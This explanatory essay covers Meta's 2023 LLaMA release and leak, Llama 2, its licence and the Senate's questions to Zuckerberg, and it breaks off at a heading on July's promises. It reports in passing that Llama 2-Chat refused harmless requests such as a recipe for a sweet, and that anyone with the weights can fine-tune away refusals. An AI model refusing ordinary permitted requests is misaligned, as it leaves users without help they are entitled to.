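# Mark Zuckerberg, the first Llama releases and Washington's response in 2023

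## What did Meta release in February 2023, and how did the model escape?

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers. About a week later, anyone could download it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) were keeping their newest models on their own machines, and the episode intensified a debate about whether companies should release such models at all. That debate soon reached the US Senate and the White House.

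A language model predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Everything it has learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. These numbers are also called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's involvement. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot, and it can also make a chatbot stop refusing requests.

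Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private. Users of such a closed model send text to the maker's website or programming interface and get an answer back, so the maker can filter requests or block a customer. A model has open weights if the public can download them, whatever the licence says about their use. "Open source" is an older and stricter software term for code that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Zuckerberg calls Meta's models open source, but critics dispute the label. LLaMA fitted none of these categories neatly at its release, because Meta shared the weights only with people it had approved, and only for research.

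### A smaller model, trained for longer

LLaMA came in four sizes, which Meta rounded to 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, explained the reasoning behind these sizes. Earlier work had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and had recommended, for example, training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's team objected that this ignores the cost of running the model, which a developer pays with every answer. A smaller model trained for longer than that rule advises costs more to train but less to use. So they trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The smallest got about 150 tokens per parameter and was still improving when training ended.

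The training text came from public sources. Two-thirds came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest included Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and two collections of books. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors (GPUs), which few universities could have afforded.

The result that drew most attention was that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most of the tests the team ran. Touvron and colleagues had scores for both models on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, and the smaller model did better on five, by margins of 0.3 to more than 17 points. It also ran on a single GPU. GPT-3 dated from 2020, so this was more a gain in efficiency than an advance on the best models. The 65-billion-parameter model was closer to the best systems of the day. It roughly matched Google's much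 larger PaLM, but trailed by a few points on a broad test of academic knowledge, which the team suspected was because it had been trained on too few books.

### The terms, and Zuckerberg's post

Meta's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), set out a noncommercial licence "focused on research use cases". Meta would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. It said these limits were meant to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. The limits applied to the models but not to the accompanying program code, which carried the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence, as the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) noted.

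Zuckerberg announced the release the same day in a short Facebook post. AIwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) quoted him calling LLaMA "state-of-the-art" and designed to help researchers with their work. He wrote that language models in general had shown promise in conversation, in summarising documents and in harder tasks such as solving mathematical theorems or predicting protein structures. Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Introduces Meta’s Answer to ChatGPT, LLaMA* pointed out that he did not explain which of these LLaMA itself could do. He said Meta was "committed to this open model of research" and would make LLaMA available to "the AI research community", but he did not promise it to the public or to businesses.

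Within hours, Wagner and Bass (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering*, described the model as open-source, which Zuckerberg had not done in his post. They also reported, as he had not, that Microsoft was putting billions into OpenAI, that Google was testing its own chatbot, and that Meta had quickly withdrawn its previous language model, Galactica, after researchers found it giving out biased and inaccurate information.

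### From an e-mailed link to 4chan

To get LLaMA legitimately, an applicant filled in a web form, and on approval Meta e-mailed a personal download link, according to the instructions on Meta's *LLaMA* page at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On Friday 3 March somebody posted the whole set of files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent has no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them on to others. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and said they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

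Someone then submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The newsletter Last Week in AI called this hilarious. Whoever made the torrent had also left their personal download link from Meta among the files. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), found that the link still worked and was much faster than the torrent, and made this public. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser had left a party at about two in the morning to download the model, and 90 minutes later had a complete copy on another company's servers. (Presser had earlier compiled Books3, one of the book collections on which Meta trained LLaMA.) Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker from the link and did not believe the leaker was an employee.

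Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that hosted copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reproduced a notice in which the company called them an "unauthorized distribution" of its property. The requests went on for weeks. A copyright notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, led GitHub to act at once against a network of 403 repositories, which comprised the original and the copies that users had made of it. Meta also defended its release strategy. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practice.

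### Why nobody can recall weights

The takedowns could make LLaMA harder to find but could not bring it back, because the models were small enough for people to copy and keep. LLaMA's weights used 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The smallest takes up about 14 gigabytes. Using the exact counts in the paper, all four together should come to 234.8 gigabytes, and the download that shawwn posted was 235.2. Those files contain everything produced by those weeks of training on 2,048 processors. Every copy is as good as the first, works offline and never contacts Meta.

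Programmers can also shrink the files by rounding the weights, which they call quantization. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, but a model still works tolerably with each weight rounded to one of only 16 values, which takes four bits. At half a byte per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 gigabytes, less than the memory of a cheap laptop. The actual file was about 4 gigabytes because it also stores the scale used to round each group of weights.

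Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a program that did this, llama.cpp, on 10 March, one week after the torrent. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (simonw, 2023) that he had the 7-billion-parameter model running on a laptop that night and the 13-billion model by morning. He had expected to wait years for that. Within three days other people had it working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token, so a hundred-token reply would have taken about 17 minutes. Speed improved later. Willison (2023) had noted the single-GPU claim on the day of LLaMA's release. In November 2026 his blog carried a post about running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a laptop.

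LLaMA was still awkward to use, because it continued text instead of answering questions. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University addressed this with *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They started from 175 instructions and answers written by people and had one of OpenAI's commercial models, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style, for under $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca, which had cost less than $600 in total, 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. The test was limited, as the group acknowledged, because it used only five student authors and one set of prompts. The group also found that Alpaca made things up more often than OpenAI's model.

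The Stanford group kept to Meta's terms, barring commercial use and asking Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. They also warned that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they soon took down their public demonstration, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". In June, two senators used the withdrawal against Meta in a letter (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023).

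### Was the escape dangerous?

At the end of February, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drafted a newsletter item betting $100 that the weights would be on a torrent site within six months. He had to amend it before publication because they already were. *Import AI 319* (Clark, 2023) objects mainly to the pattern of such releases rather than to LLaMA itself. Clark argued that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each one in wide circulation gives someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability that no one can then withdraw. He thought Meta was shortening the time it took for a capability to spread from a few laboratories to everywhere else, and had reason to continue because it wanted to stand out from rivals by being open. He called this "a kind of 'race to the bottom'" but said that it was not necessarily bad and that people would do a good deal of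 science with LLaMA.

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought the half-open release had turned out worse than a fully open or fully closed one. The model was "still relatively closed to the public at large", Meserole told CyberScoop, but open to any malicious actor who went looking. On this view, honest researchers would wait for approval or stay away, while the approval process would stop nobody else. The first part seems too pessimistic, since many well-meaning people used llama.cpp without waiting for approval.

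The best argument on the other side came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been free to download for years, and experts had long predicted a wave of scams and disinformation, yet Narayanan and Kapoor could find no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They thought this was because propagandists and fraudsters already have enough text. Propagandists struggle to get people to believe a lie, and fraudsters struggle to find the few who will fall for a scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor took no position on whether companies should release weights, but proposed that people lower their estimate of the risk if reports of malicious use stayed absent over the next few months. They added that the firms arguing most loudly for closed models had an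 interest in doing so.

Some reports of misuse did appear. One 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, put the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chat service Discord, where people prompted it to produce hate speech. He claimed to have used a legitimate download which, if true, means the approval process had failed before anyone bypassed it. *Runaway LLaMA*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reported the episode but still concluded that openness "creates more benefits all around". In June, *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) described language models as a new weapon for radicalisation on 4chan. These uses are ugly, but far from the mass fraud that some had forecast.

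### "It did leave the building"

Zuckerberg gave his own account in June, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*. Fridman said that the model had got "quote, unquote, leaked" and suggested that Meta had probably expected it. Zuckerberg answered only that Meta had shared it with researchers. He later acknowledged that "it did leave the building" because Meta had shared it with so many of them. He showed no sign of regret, calling the projects built on LLaMA "really neat" and saying that llama.cpp had made it cheaper for Meta to run its own models.

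Fridman's quotation marks were fair, because Meta had distributed the model widely and relied on a licence to govern what happened next. Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced a release-day post in which Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's creators, announced that the weights for all models "are open and available". Clark's impression was that Meta had sent them to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address". By 18 July, when it released the successor, Llama 2, Meta (2023) had counted more than 100,000 requests for access. Not all of these were necessarily approved, and many must have come after the torrent, but a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If, purely for illustration, each recipient had one chance in a thousand of passing the files on, the chance that nobody did would be about 37 per cent with 1,000 recipients and practically nil with 10,000.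 "Leak" is accurate in that somebody broke the terms and Meta objected, but it misleads if it suggests a secret, or an accident that better security would have prevented.

Zuckerberg defended that licence by saying that people had generally respected it and that no "reputable companies" were trying to put LLaMA into commercial products. He gave no figures, though the Stanford group's caution is consistent with his claim. But reputable companies have legal and reputational reasons to comply. Meserole had been worried about people who would ignore any licence, and Zuckerberg's answer did not address them.

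## Why did Zuckerberg give the models away?

Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it lost no customers when the model leaked. On 26 April 2023, less than eight weeks after the torrent appeared, Zuckerberg built a general argument on that fact. Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked on Meta's quarterly earnings call what the company might do to make AI more open than the web and mobile phones had been. Zuckerberg's answer, in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), contains most of the commercial case he has made since.

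### The argument to investors

Zuckerberg started from what Meta sells. "We're just playing a different game on the infrastructure", he said. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and they keep much of the software behind it private because customers pay for it. Meta has no such business. Advertising brought in $28.1 billion of its $28.6 billion in revenue in the quarter he was reporting, so Meta would not lose a sale if another company used its tools for free.

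So Meta would lose little by sharing. It would gain if the rest of the industry adopted the same basic tools, because other companies would then improve them and Meta could use the improvements. Those companies would also find it easier to connect their products to Meta's. Zuckerberg cited the precedent of the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres. He said other firms' use of the designs had reduced Meta's costs. When Meta released Llama 2 in July, it also cited PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, and React, a set for making web and mobile applications. Both began at Meta and became industry standards.

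Zuckerberg was willing to share "the basic models" but wanted to keep private whatever Meta built to give its own products unique value. Meta had never published the code of its core products and did not intend to.

Two months later he gave more reasons on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said many of the best researchers want to know they can publish, so openness was "part of the deal" Meta offered them. Outside engineers were also saving Meta money, as llama.cpp had shown. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were each building a single assistant for everybody, but he expected people to want many. A shop, for example, needs an AI that will not recommend a competitor's goods, and a musician might want one to talk to fans. He thought open release suited this plan, because building so many different AIs would take many people. But Meta could also let businesses customise a model that stayed on Meta's own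 machines, so this is more a reason to make models adaptable than to give away the weights.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg added what he called a "major reason" (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*). Meta had spent years building apps for Apple's phones under Apple's rules, and he did not want a competitor to have the same hold over its AI. Meta could avoid that by training a model and keeping it private, so giving the model away helps only if it stops a rival's closed model from becoming the one everybody else builds on.

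### The debate inside Meta

Some of Zuckerberg's staff had warned him against open release. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's legal and policy teams reminded him of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on its platforms, and feared that Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions used its AI. Two people familiar with the concerns of Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told the newspaper she had warned him that the approach could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company. At a meeting in late January 2023, he told executives he had decided. Newstead's forecast was sound, since two senators were asking about the leak by June.

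GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* credits the proposal to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and describes Meta as frustrated that ChatGPT was getting all the attention. Zuckerberg has said less about the disagreement. He told Fridman that Meta had put off the question of commercial use when it released the first model. Asked whether there was internal debate about opening the second, he replied that the question was how to do it. He also defended the policy to employees at an internal meeting that month, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

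### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and each came in a base version and one fine-tuned for conversation, Llama 2-Chat. Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that they trained the models on 2 trillion tokens, 40 per cent more than the largest LLaMA models had received. The new models could also take in twice as much text at once as the LLaMA models.

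The largest base model scored 68.9 on a broad test of academic knowledge, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but far below GPT-4's 86.4. It was weaker at programming, solving 29.9 per cent of a set of problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 per cent and GPT-4 solved 67.0 per cent. Human raters rated the largest chat model about as good as ChatGPT, although none of their 4,000 prompts involved coding or reasoning. The researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar view of the chat models in Interconnects' *Llama 2*.

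In June Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta was training the next version of Llama on more data "from across our services", but in July the Llama 2 team wrote that it had used no data from Meta's products or services. The plan may have changed, or he may have misspoken.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the release of Llama 2 on stage at a Microsoft conference, and Meta named Microsoft its "preferred partner". Microsoft had a reason to support Llama 2 despite having invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*), because it rents out computers and can earn money whichever model its customers run on them. According to Investment Wiki's summary, Zuckerberg explained the partnership to investors by saying that Microsoft had a public cloud and Meta did not plan to build one. The partnership was not exclusive,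 and Amazon's cloud and the model-sharing site Hugging Face also offered Llama 2.

Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that he was releasing the model because "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open". By then OpenAI had moved away from open releases. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

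### How Meta made the chat model safer

Meta's contractors first wrote 27,540 examples of prompts with good answers. Annotators then compared pairs of answers from the model, chose the better one and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models, which score answers. One rated helpfulness and the other safety, because instructions for making a bomb could be helpful and still unsafe.

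A reward model is trained to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. If the two scores are *r*<sub>c</sub> and *r*<sub>r</sub>, training reduces the penalty −log σ(*r*<sub>c</sub> − *r*<sub>r</sub>), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.69 when the scores are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's lead increases and grows when the rejected answer scores higher. Where annotators had a strong preference, Meta required a wider gap between the scores. The largest chat model then produced several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the chat models on the selected answers. The final round added reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model directly towards higher scores.

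More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, red-teamed the models, deliberately trying to get harmful output from them. At first, each tester of the 7-billion-parameter model found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a violation of Meta's rules. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45 an hour. Meta also tested whether the models would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and described its findings as marginal. Meta held back a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently.

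The share of toxic answers from the 70-billion-parameter model on an automated test of hateful language fell from 24.6 per cent before fine-tuning to 0.01 per cent afterwards. Meta also ran about 2,000 hostile prompts through its own and other companies' chat models, with three people rating each answer. Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warned that the comparison probably favoured their model, since the raters applied Meta's content standards.

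Users soon complained of the opposite fault, a model that refused harmless requests. Meta had put such refusals at about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, but a commentator on the forum LessWrong dismissed that figure as plainly false in *Llama We Doing This Again?*. Meta acknowledged a much higher rate on 210 prompts chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. People who set out to probe a new chatbot ask many questions like that.

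All this work went into the chat models, but Meta also released the base models. It had deliberately left toxic text in their training data, partly so that developers could use them for tasks such as detecting hate speech. On the toxicity test the largest base model did worse than the largest LLaMA, with 24.6 per cent against 21.8. Meta left it to developers to add protections, and supplied a *Responsible Use Guide* on safe development and deployment, along with sample code for filtering inputs and outputs. The guide was advisory, and only the licence and a separate list of prohibited uses were binding.

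### The 700 million clause

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let almost anyone use, alter and redistribute the models for free, including in commercial products. The main exception was that a company had to ask Meta for a separate licence if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. Meta could refuse at its sole discretion.

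Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, identified the social media rivals that the licence's user limit appeared to cover. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, analysts projected 834 million for TikTok, and the Chinese app WeChat had passed the 700 million mark in 2016. Meta declined to comment, but Zuckerberg gave a different target on the 26 July earnings call. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update* quotes him as saying that Meta should get a portion of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell Llama through their clouds. If that was the purpose, a user limit was an imprecise way to achieve it, because a small cloud company could resell Llama 2 without paying, while a large social network needed permission even to use it in its own app.

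The clause also seems not to have applied to OpenAI. Lambert told Robison that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users, which put OpenAI on its own far below the threshold. But the licence also barred everyone, including OpenAI, from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

The limit applied only to a company's user count in June 2023. A start-up with 5 million users that month could grow to 800 million three years later and still use Llama 2 without asking Meta's permission. This kept out companies that were already very large while assuring founders that they would not lose the model if their companies grew. Meta reset the date for later models. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same threshold but ties it to that version's release date, so the start-up would need permission for any version released after it had passed the threshold.

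### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. That definition bars licences that discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of use. Llama 2's user threshold discriminated against a group, and its list of prohibited uses discriminated against fields of use. The organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* said that it did not question Meta's wish to restrict competitors, but had asked Meta to correct the label.

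Meta's list of prohibited uses covers terrorism, fraud and child abuse, but also controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure, where the Open Source Initiative thought AI might do a lot of good. It argued more generally that nobody can know in advance what people will do with a tool. Linux, an open-source operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence didn't restrict such uses. Even requiring users to obey the law causes problems if laws conflict or are unjust. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its own language models, shared the objection and accused Meta of spreading misinformation about the licence, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

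Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, argued in a reply carried by TechYes (2023) in October that AI models carry more risks than ordinary software, including a greater risk of liability if their output infringes copyright, and that licences should evolve to fit them. This is a fair reason to write a new kind of licence, but it does not explain why Meta should call the result open source. Nor does it explain the 700 million clause, which concerns competition. Zuckerberg kept the label, calling Llama 2 an "open source project" on the July earnings call, according to TechYes' *From ChatGPT to Gemini*. More than a year later, the Open Source Initiative was still complaining in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences failed the definition too. "Open weights" is a neutral description of what Meta released.

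### What Meta got back

Meta got some of the benefits Zuckerberg had predicted. Llama.cpp produced savings, though he gave no figure. Meta's reputation also improved. Fortune (2024) reported that by late 2024 developers in Silicon Valley saw Zuckerberg as a champion of "democratizing tech". Two years earlier, people had been mocking him over the metaverse, his project for virtual worlds.

Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 not to expect much money from the cloud deals in the near term, and his finance chief, Susan Li, did not expect Llama to become a separate line of revenue. Meta later asked its partners to share the cost of building Llama, and apparently none agreed, according to the technology commentator M.G. Siegler, who asked why anyone would pay for a model they could get for free.

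The comparison with PyTorch is weak because outside improvements to Llama are harder to combine. When an outside engineer fixes a fault in PyTorch, the fix can go into the shared code for everyone to use. A company that fine-tunes Llama has made a separate model, and there is no comparably simple way to merge its improvements into Meta's. Under the Llama 2 licence, the company owned its modifications and had no duty to share them with Meta. Meta can still benefit from outside software for running the models, and from new training methods if people publish them, but it has to pay for training each new generation itself.

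The appeal to researchers also proved fragile, because it depended on Meta continuing to let them publish freely. In 2025 Meta tightened internal review of its research laboratory's publications, and LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

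### Did it work only because Meta was behind?

Meta had less to lose by giving its models away because it was behind. In 2023 a competitor could already pay OpenAI for a better model, so downloading Llama 2 mainly saved it money rather than giving it a new ability. A free model also put pressure on the prices of companies that charged for theirs, as Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester told Robison. If Meta had owned the best model in the world, it would have been giving its rivals something they could not get elsewhere. Still, the central premise of the April argument, that Meta sells advertising and not access to models, would hold even if Meta were in the lead.

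Meta's later conduct does not fit the theory that it gave away only second-rate models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg released Llama 3.1 and claimed that it offered better cost and performance than closed models, Shibu reported. Meta's doubts about openness came a year later, when it was struggling. It had delayed Behemoth, its largest model, because of disappointing results, and senior members of its new superintelligence laboratory discussed building a closed model instead, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A spokesperson said Meta's position on open source was "unchanged". Executives had also talked of "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, Quartz reported.

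Cost probably matters more than rank. Training all the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of GPU time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $6.6 million, not counting staff, annotators or failed experiments. Meta planned to spend at least $30 billion on data centres and other capital projects the same year. A company can give away something at that price in the hope of vague future benefits, but it will think more carefully before giving away a model that costs a hundred times as much.

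The distinction Zuckerberg drew in April 2023 between models and products also becomes harder to apply as models improve. He could share the model and keep the product because they were separate, like a server design and Instagram, but with an AI assistant the model is most of the product.

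## What did Washington ask of Meta, and what did it get?

On 6 June 2023, three months after the torrent appeared, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Zuckerberg with questions about the leak. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told that subcommittee in May that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. In July the White House obtained promises from Meta and six other companies.

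### The senators' case

Blumenthal and Hawley devoted a full paragraph of their letter to the benefits of openness, and they did not argue that companies should keep every model closed (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They accepted that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if they have the whole model, and that this research is harder on closed systems such as GPT-4 or Google's Bard. They also worried that the big technology companies would become harder to challenge if only a few firms had the expertise.

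The senators thought closed models were easier to control, "at least at this stage of technology's development", because their makers could respond once abuse began. They acknowledged that people had misused closed models too, and that some had already used ChatGPT to help with malware, phishing and fraud. But the maker of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter, and the change reaches all users at once. Someone who has downloaded a model can ignore the new version and keep using the old one.

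LLaMA was a good example, since Meta had failed to get the copies back with takedown notices. But this argument shows only that a mistaken release would be permanent. Whether releasing LLaMA was a mistake depends on how much harm people could do with it, and the senators had little evidence of that. They cited a report of people using LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, a dating app, and wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting it. Their most serious example was a different kind of model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real people. They also seem to have garbled a statistic, writing that such fakes feature women 96 per cent of the time. The headline in their footnote, in the copy from the U.S. Senate (2023), gives 96 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

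The senators then compared how two models handled a request to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money". They wrote that ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA would produce the note, along with answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The two were not directly comparable, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA was a base model. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* warned that the model had not been trained with human feedback and could produce toxic or false text as a result. The senators could fairly answer that the lack of such training was their complaint. Still, built-in refusals would have given less protection than the comparison suggests, because anyone with the weights can remove them by fine-tuning.

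### Did Meta ignore the ethics of release?

The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They called it stunning that Meta, in its paper and model card, seemed not even to consider the ethics of making the model public, and they pointed to the much fuller documentation OpenAI had published for GPT-4.

Meta did warn of biased, offensive and false output in the "Ethical considerations" section of the model card, where it also listed misinformation among the risky uses. Touvron and colleagues tested for some of these faults. They had the LLaMA models complete about 100,000 prompts and used an automated service to score the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128 on ordinary prompts and did slightly worse, at 0.141, on prompts that asked it to be polite and respectful. On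 a test of truthfulness, it gave true answers 57 per cent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-3. The team wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

But almost all of this concerns bad output that a well-meaning user might get by accident. The senators were right on the narrower point that neither document discusses what a fraudster could do with the weights, or what would follow if they spread beyond the approved researchers. Touvron and colleagues mentioned only the benefits of the release, saying it would speed up research and help reduce known problems such as bias.

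The senators had less basis for suggesting that Meta had made no assessment, because a company can assess a risk without publishing the result. Meta's legal and policy staff had warned Zuckerberg about misuse before he decided, according to The New York Times. The senators asked their first question to find out whether anybody at Meta had turned those warnings into a proper estimate of the risk.

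### Nine questions and the replies

Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers to nine questions by 15 June, nine days later. On the February release, they asked whether Meta had assessed the chance that LLaMA would reach unapproved people, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and what it had done in training to prevent abuse. They also asked what Meta had done since the leak, including whether it was tracking the use of LLaMA for fraud and spam on its own platforms.

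Other questions were about future releases: whether Meta had considered letting researchers use a model on Meta's machines instead of sending them the weights, whether it would withhold models above a certain size or level of capability from the public, and whether it would publish its risk assessments, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. The last two questions, about privacy, were whether Meta had trained LLaMA on data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when it used personal data in AI research.

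Supporters of open-source AI took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told VentureBeat that it was a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to put pressure on the platforms that host open models, and so regulate open source without passing a law. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, suspected that Microsoft was trying to hold back a competitor through OpenAI, as it had once tried to hold back Linux. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence that OpenAI was involved, and the idea fits poorly with the senators' warning about entrenching the biggest firms.

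Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI Lab, agreed that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but pointed out that it was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than models already free to download. He did not consider the risk unacceptable, and thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. He still urged the government and AI researchers to develop rules that would apply to everyone.

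Manning and Falcon also said that LLaMA was not as good as a newer open model, also called Falcon, from an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. But in the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that the largest LLaMA outscored the 40-billion-parameter Falcon on all eight groups of tests they used. Even so, the Emirati release showed a limit to what the senators could achieve, since they had no comparable influence over a laboratory backed by a foreign government.

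Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models on a recreation of LLaMA's training data, had helped create a widely used spam filter. He said spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. This is a good answer on bulk spam, but it is less convincing on the senators' example of a son in trouble, where the fraud depends on a believable letter.

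Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research".

### What Meta had answered by July

Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter, with much more documentation than it had provided for LLaMA. The documentation covered some of what the senators had asked about. Meta may also have replied to the subcommittee directly.

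The clearest improvement was on preventing abuse. Meta described its safety training and red-teaming of the chat models at length, which came close to the public documentation the senators wanted. Meta's Responsible Use Guide shows developers how to choose a use for the model, fine-tune it, and filter its inputs and outputs. The guide is useful to companies that want a safe product, but the senators were more concerned about people without that aim.

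Meta also answered the question about user data, at least for these two models. It said it had not trained Llama 2 on data from its own products or services. For the first LLaMA, the February paper had already listed all seven sources of its training text, and none was a Meta product. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta now trains models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. A paper on Llama 2 could not settle the senators' broader question about when Meta uses personal data in AI research.

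Meta's answer on future releases has to be inferred from what it did. The senators had asked whether it might give researchers access without giving them the weights, but Meta gave the weights to almost everyone. They had also asked about a limit on size or capability. Meta held back its 34-billion-parameter model because it had not finished red-teaming it, but released the larger and more capable 70-billion-parameter model. So Meta did require enough testing before release, but it did not set the kind of limit the senators had asked about.

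Meta's answers about the February release were the weakest. The senators had asked how many requests for LLaMA it approved and on what criteria, but Meta said only that it had received more than 100,000. Its takedown notices showed some effort to remove copies, but not whether it was looking for their use in fraud on Facebook or WhatsApp. Llama 2's documentation described the new model and did not show what Meta had known or assessed before releasing the old one.

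### The promises of 21 July

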